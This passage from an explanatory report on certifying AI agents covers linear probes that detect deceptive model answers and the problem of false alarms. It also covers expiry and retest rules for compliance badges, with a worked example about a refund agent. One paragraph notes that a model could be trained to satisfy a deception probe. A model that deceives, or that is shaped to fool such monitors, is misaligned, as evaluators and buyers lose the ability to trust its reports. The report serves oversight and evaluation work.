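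Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. One method they propose is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern, such as deception, in the model's internal signals. They cite a study in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with these rates would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught, so an alarm would justify a closer look but would not prove deception.

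They also concede that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Their proposed pilot therefore adds two other kinds of internal evidence: switching off parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would have to try to reproduce all three and publish the result even if the attempt failed. They think probes and small-scale switching-off tests are feasible now on small and medium-sized models, but the full set is not yet feasible on the largest.

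### How a true result goes out of date

A test result applies to the version of the agent that the testers examined. The developer may later change the model, the prompt or the tools, and the retailer can change the agent too, for instance by raising the refund limit before Christmas and forgetting to lower it afterwards.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as a company's safety culture, a review whenever there is a new release or serious incident, and software to monitor whatever changes fastest.

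Standard owners have four main ways to deal with outdated claims, and they can combine them.

| Rule | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version-bound claim | The claim names the version that somebody tested | Buyers have to notice that they are using another version |
| Annual expiry | The claim ends after a year unless the developer renews it | The agent can change many times in a year |
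| Retesting on material change | The developer must retest after any important change | Somebody has to decide what is important, and it is usually the developer |
| Automatic withdrawal | The badge disappears when the running version no longer matches the tested one | Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt could remove the badge |

ACGP uses parts of the first three. A claim applies to one version of ACGP, and the test report must include an expiry date. Developers must also rerun the affected tests after "relevant minor or major version changes", but not after a patch, the smallest kind of update, meant for bug fixes. This is stricter than the January draft, which also made retesting optional after minor updates. ACGP is still an alpha release, and its maintainers warn that they may make incompatible changes before the stable version, so today's claims could soon refer to obsolete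 rules.

It isn't clear whether the exemption for patches refers to new versions of ACGP or of the developer's product. If it refers to the product, the developer has a reason to call an update 4.2.1 instead of 4.3. The rule also doesn't mention the model, the prompts or the tools. Corran Software could replace the scoring model in Corran Gate and call the change a patch, even though it might alter every score the product produces.

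Microsoft's rules for its toolkit are looser, since they let old claims stand after new versions of the specifications appear. This is defensible when a claim names its version, because "passed the version 1.0 tests" is still true after version 2.0 comes out. Developers should record which version they tested against, but Microsoft's list of conforming products has no column for it. A buyer who sees only the word "Standard" can't tell whether the claim is old.

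### One agent, twelve months and one badge

Suppose Corran's refund agent passes all its tests on 1 January and gets a badge for the year. Corran then releases eleven updates, one on the first of each remaining month. Three of them are important, and each of those has a 15% chance of introducing a fault that the tests would catch. The other eight have a 1% chance each. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that retesting finds every such fault and that Corran fixes it before release.

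The last three columns show the chance that the agent in use would still pass, depending on when Corran retests it.

| Month | Update | Once a year | Every three months | After each important change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| February | Prompt wording | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| March | **New underlying model** | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| April | Small fix | 83% | 100% | 99% |
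| May | Small fix | 82% | 99% | 98% |
| June | **New payment tool** | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| July | Small fix | 69% | 100% | 99% |
| August | Prompt wording | 69% | 99% | 98% |
| September | **Refunds up to €500 without approval** | 58% | 84% | 100% |
| October | Small fix | 58% | 100% | 99% |
| November | Small fix | 57% | 99% | 98% |
| December | Prompt wording | 57% | 98% | 97% |

By December the badge is still valid, but the chance that the agent would pass again is not much above 50%. Averaged over the year, that chance is 74% with annual testing, 96% with quarterly testing and 99% with testing after each important change. The last two both take four tests in the year, but testing after important changes does better because the tests come when the risk is highest.

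That advantage depends on Corran admitting which changes are important. If it called all eleven updates minor, it would never retest and would end up with the figures in the annual column. Quarterly tests don't depend on the developer's honesty, so a standard owner could require them as well as a retest after a new model.

A version-bound badge would need no extra tests. It would name version 4.0, which the retailer would run for only 31 days of the year. For the other 334 days, the badge would be accurate but would describe a different version, and a retailer who compared version numbers would know to ask for newer results.

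The outcome would be different if the badge were for Corran Gate, the governance layer. None of the eleven updates changes Corran Gate, so a claim that it follows its specification could stay true all year while the agent got steadily worse. The deployment could also get worse without any update from Corran. For example, if the only employee who approves refunds went on holiday in August and nobody took over the queue, none of the four rules would require a new test.
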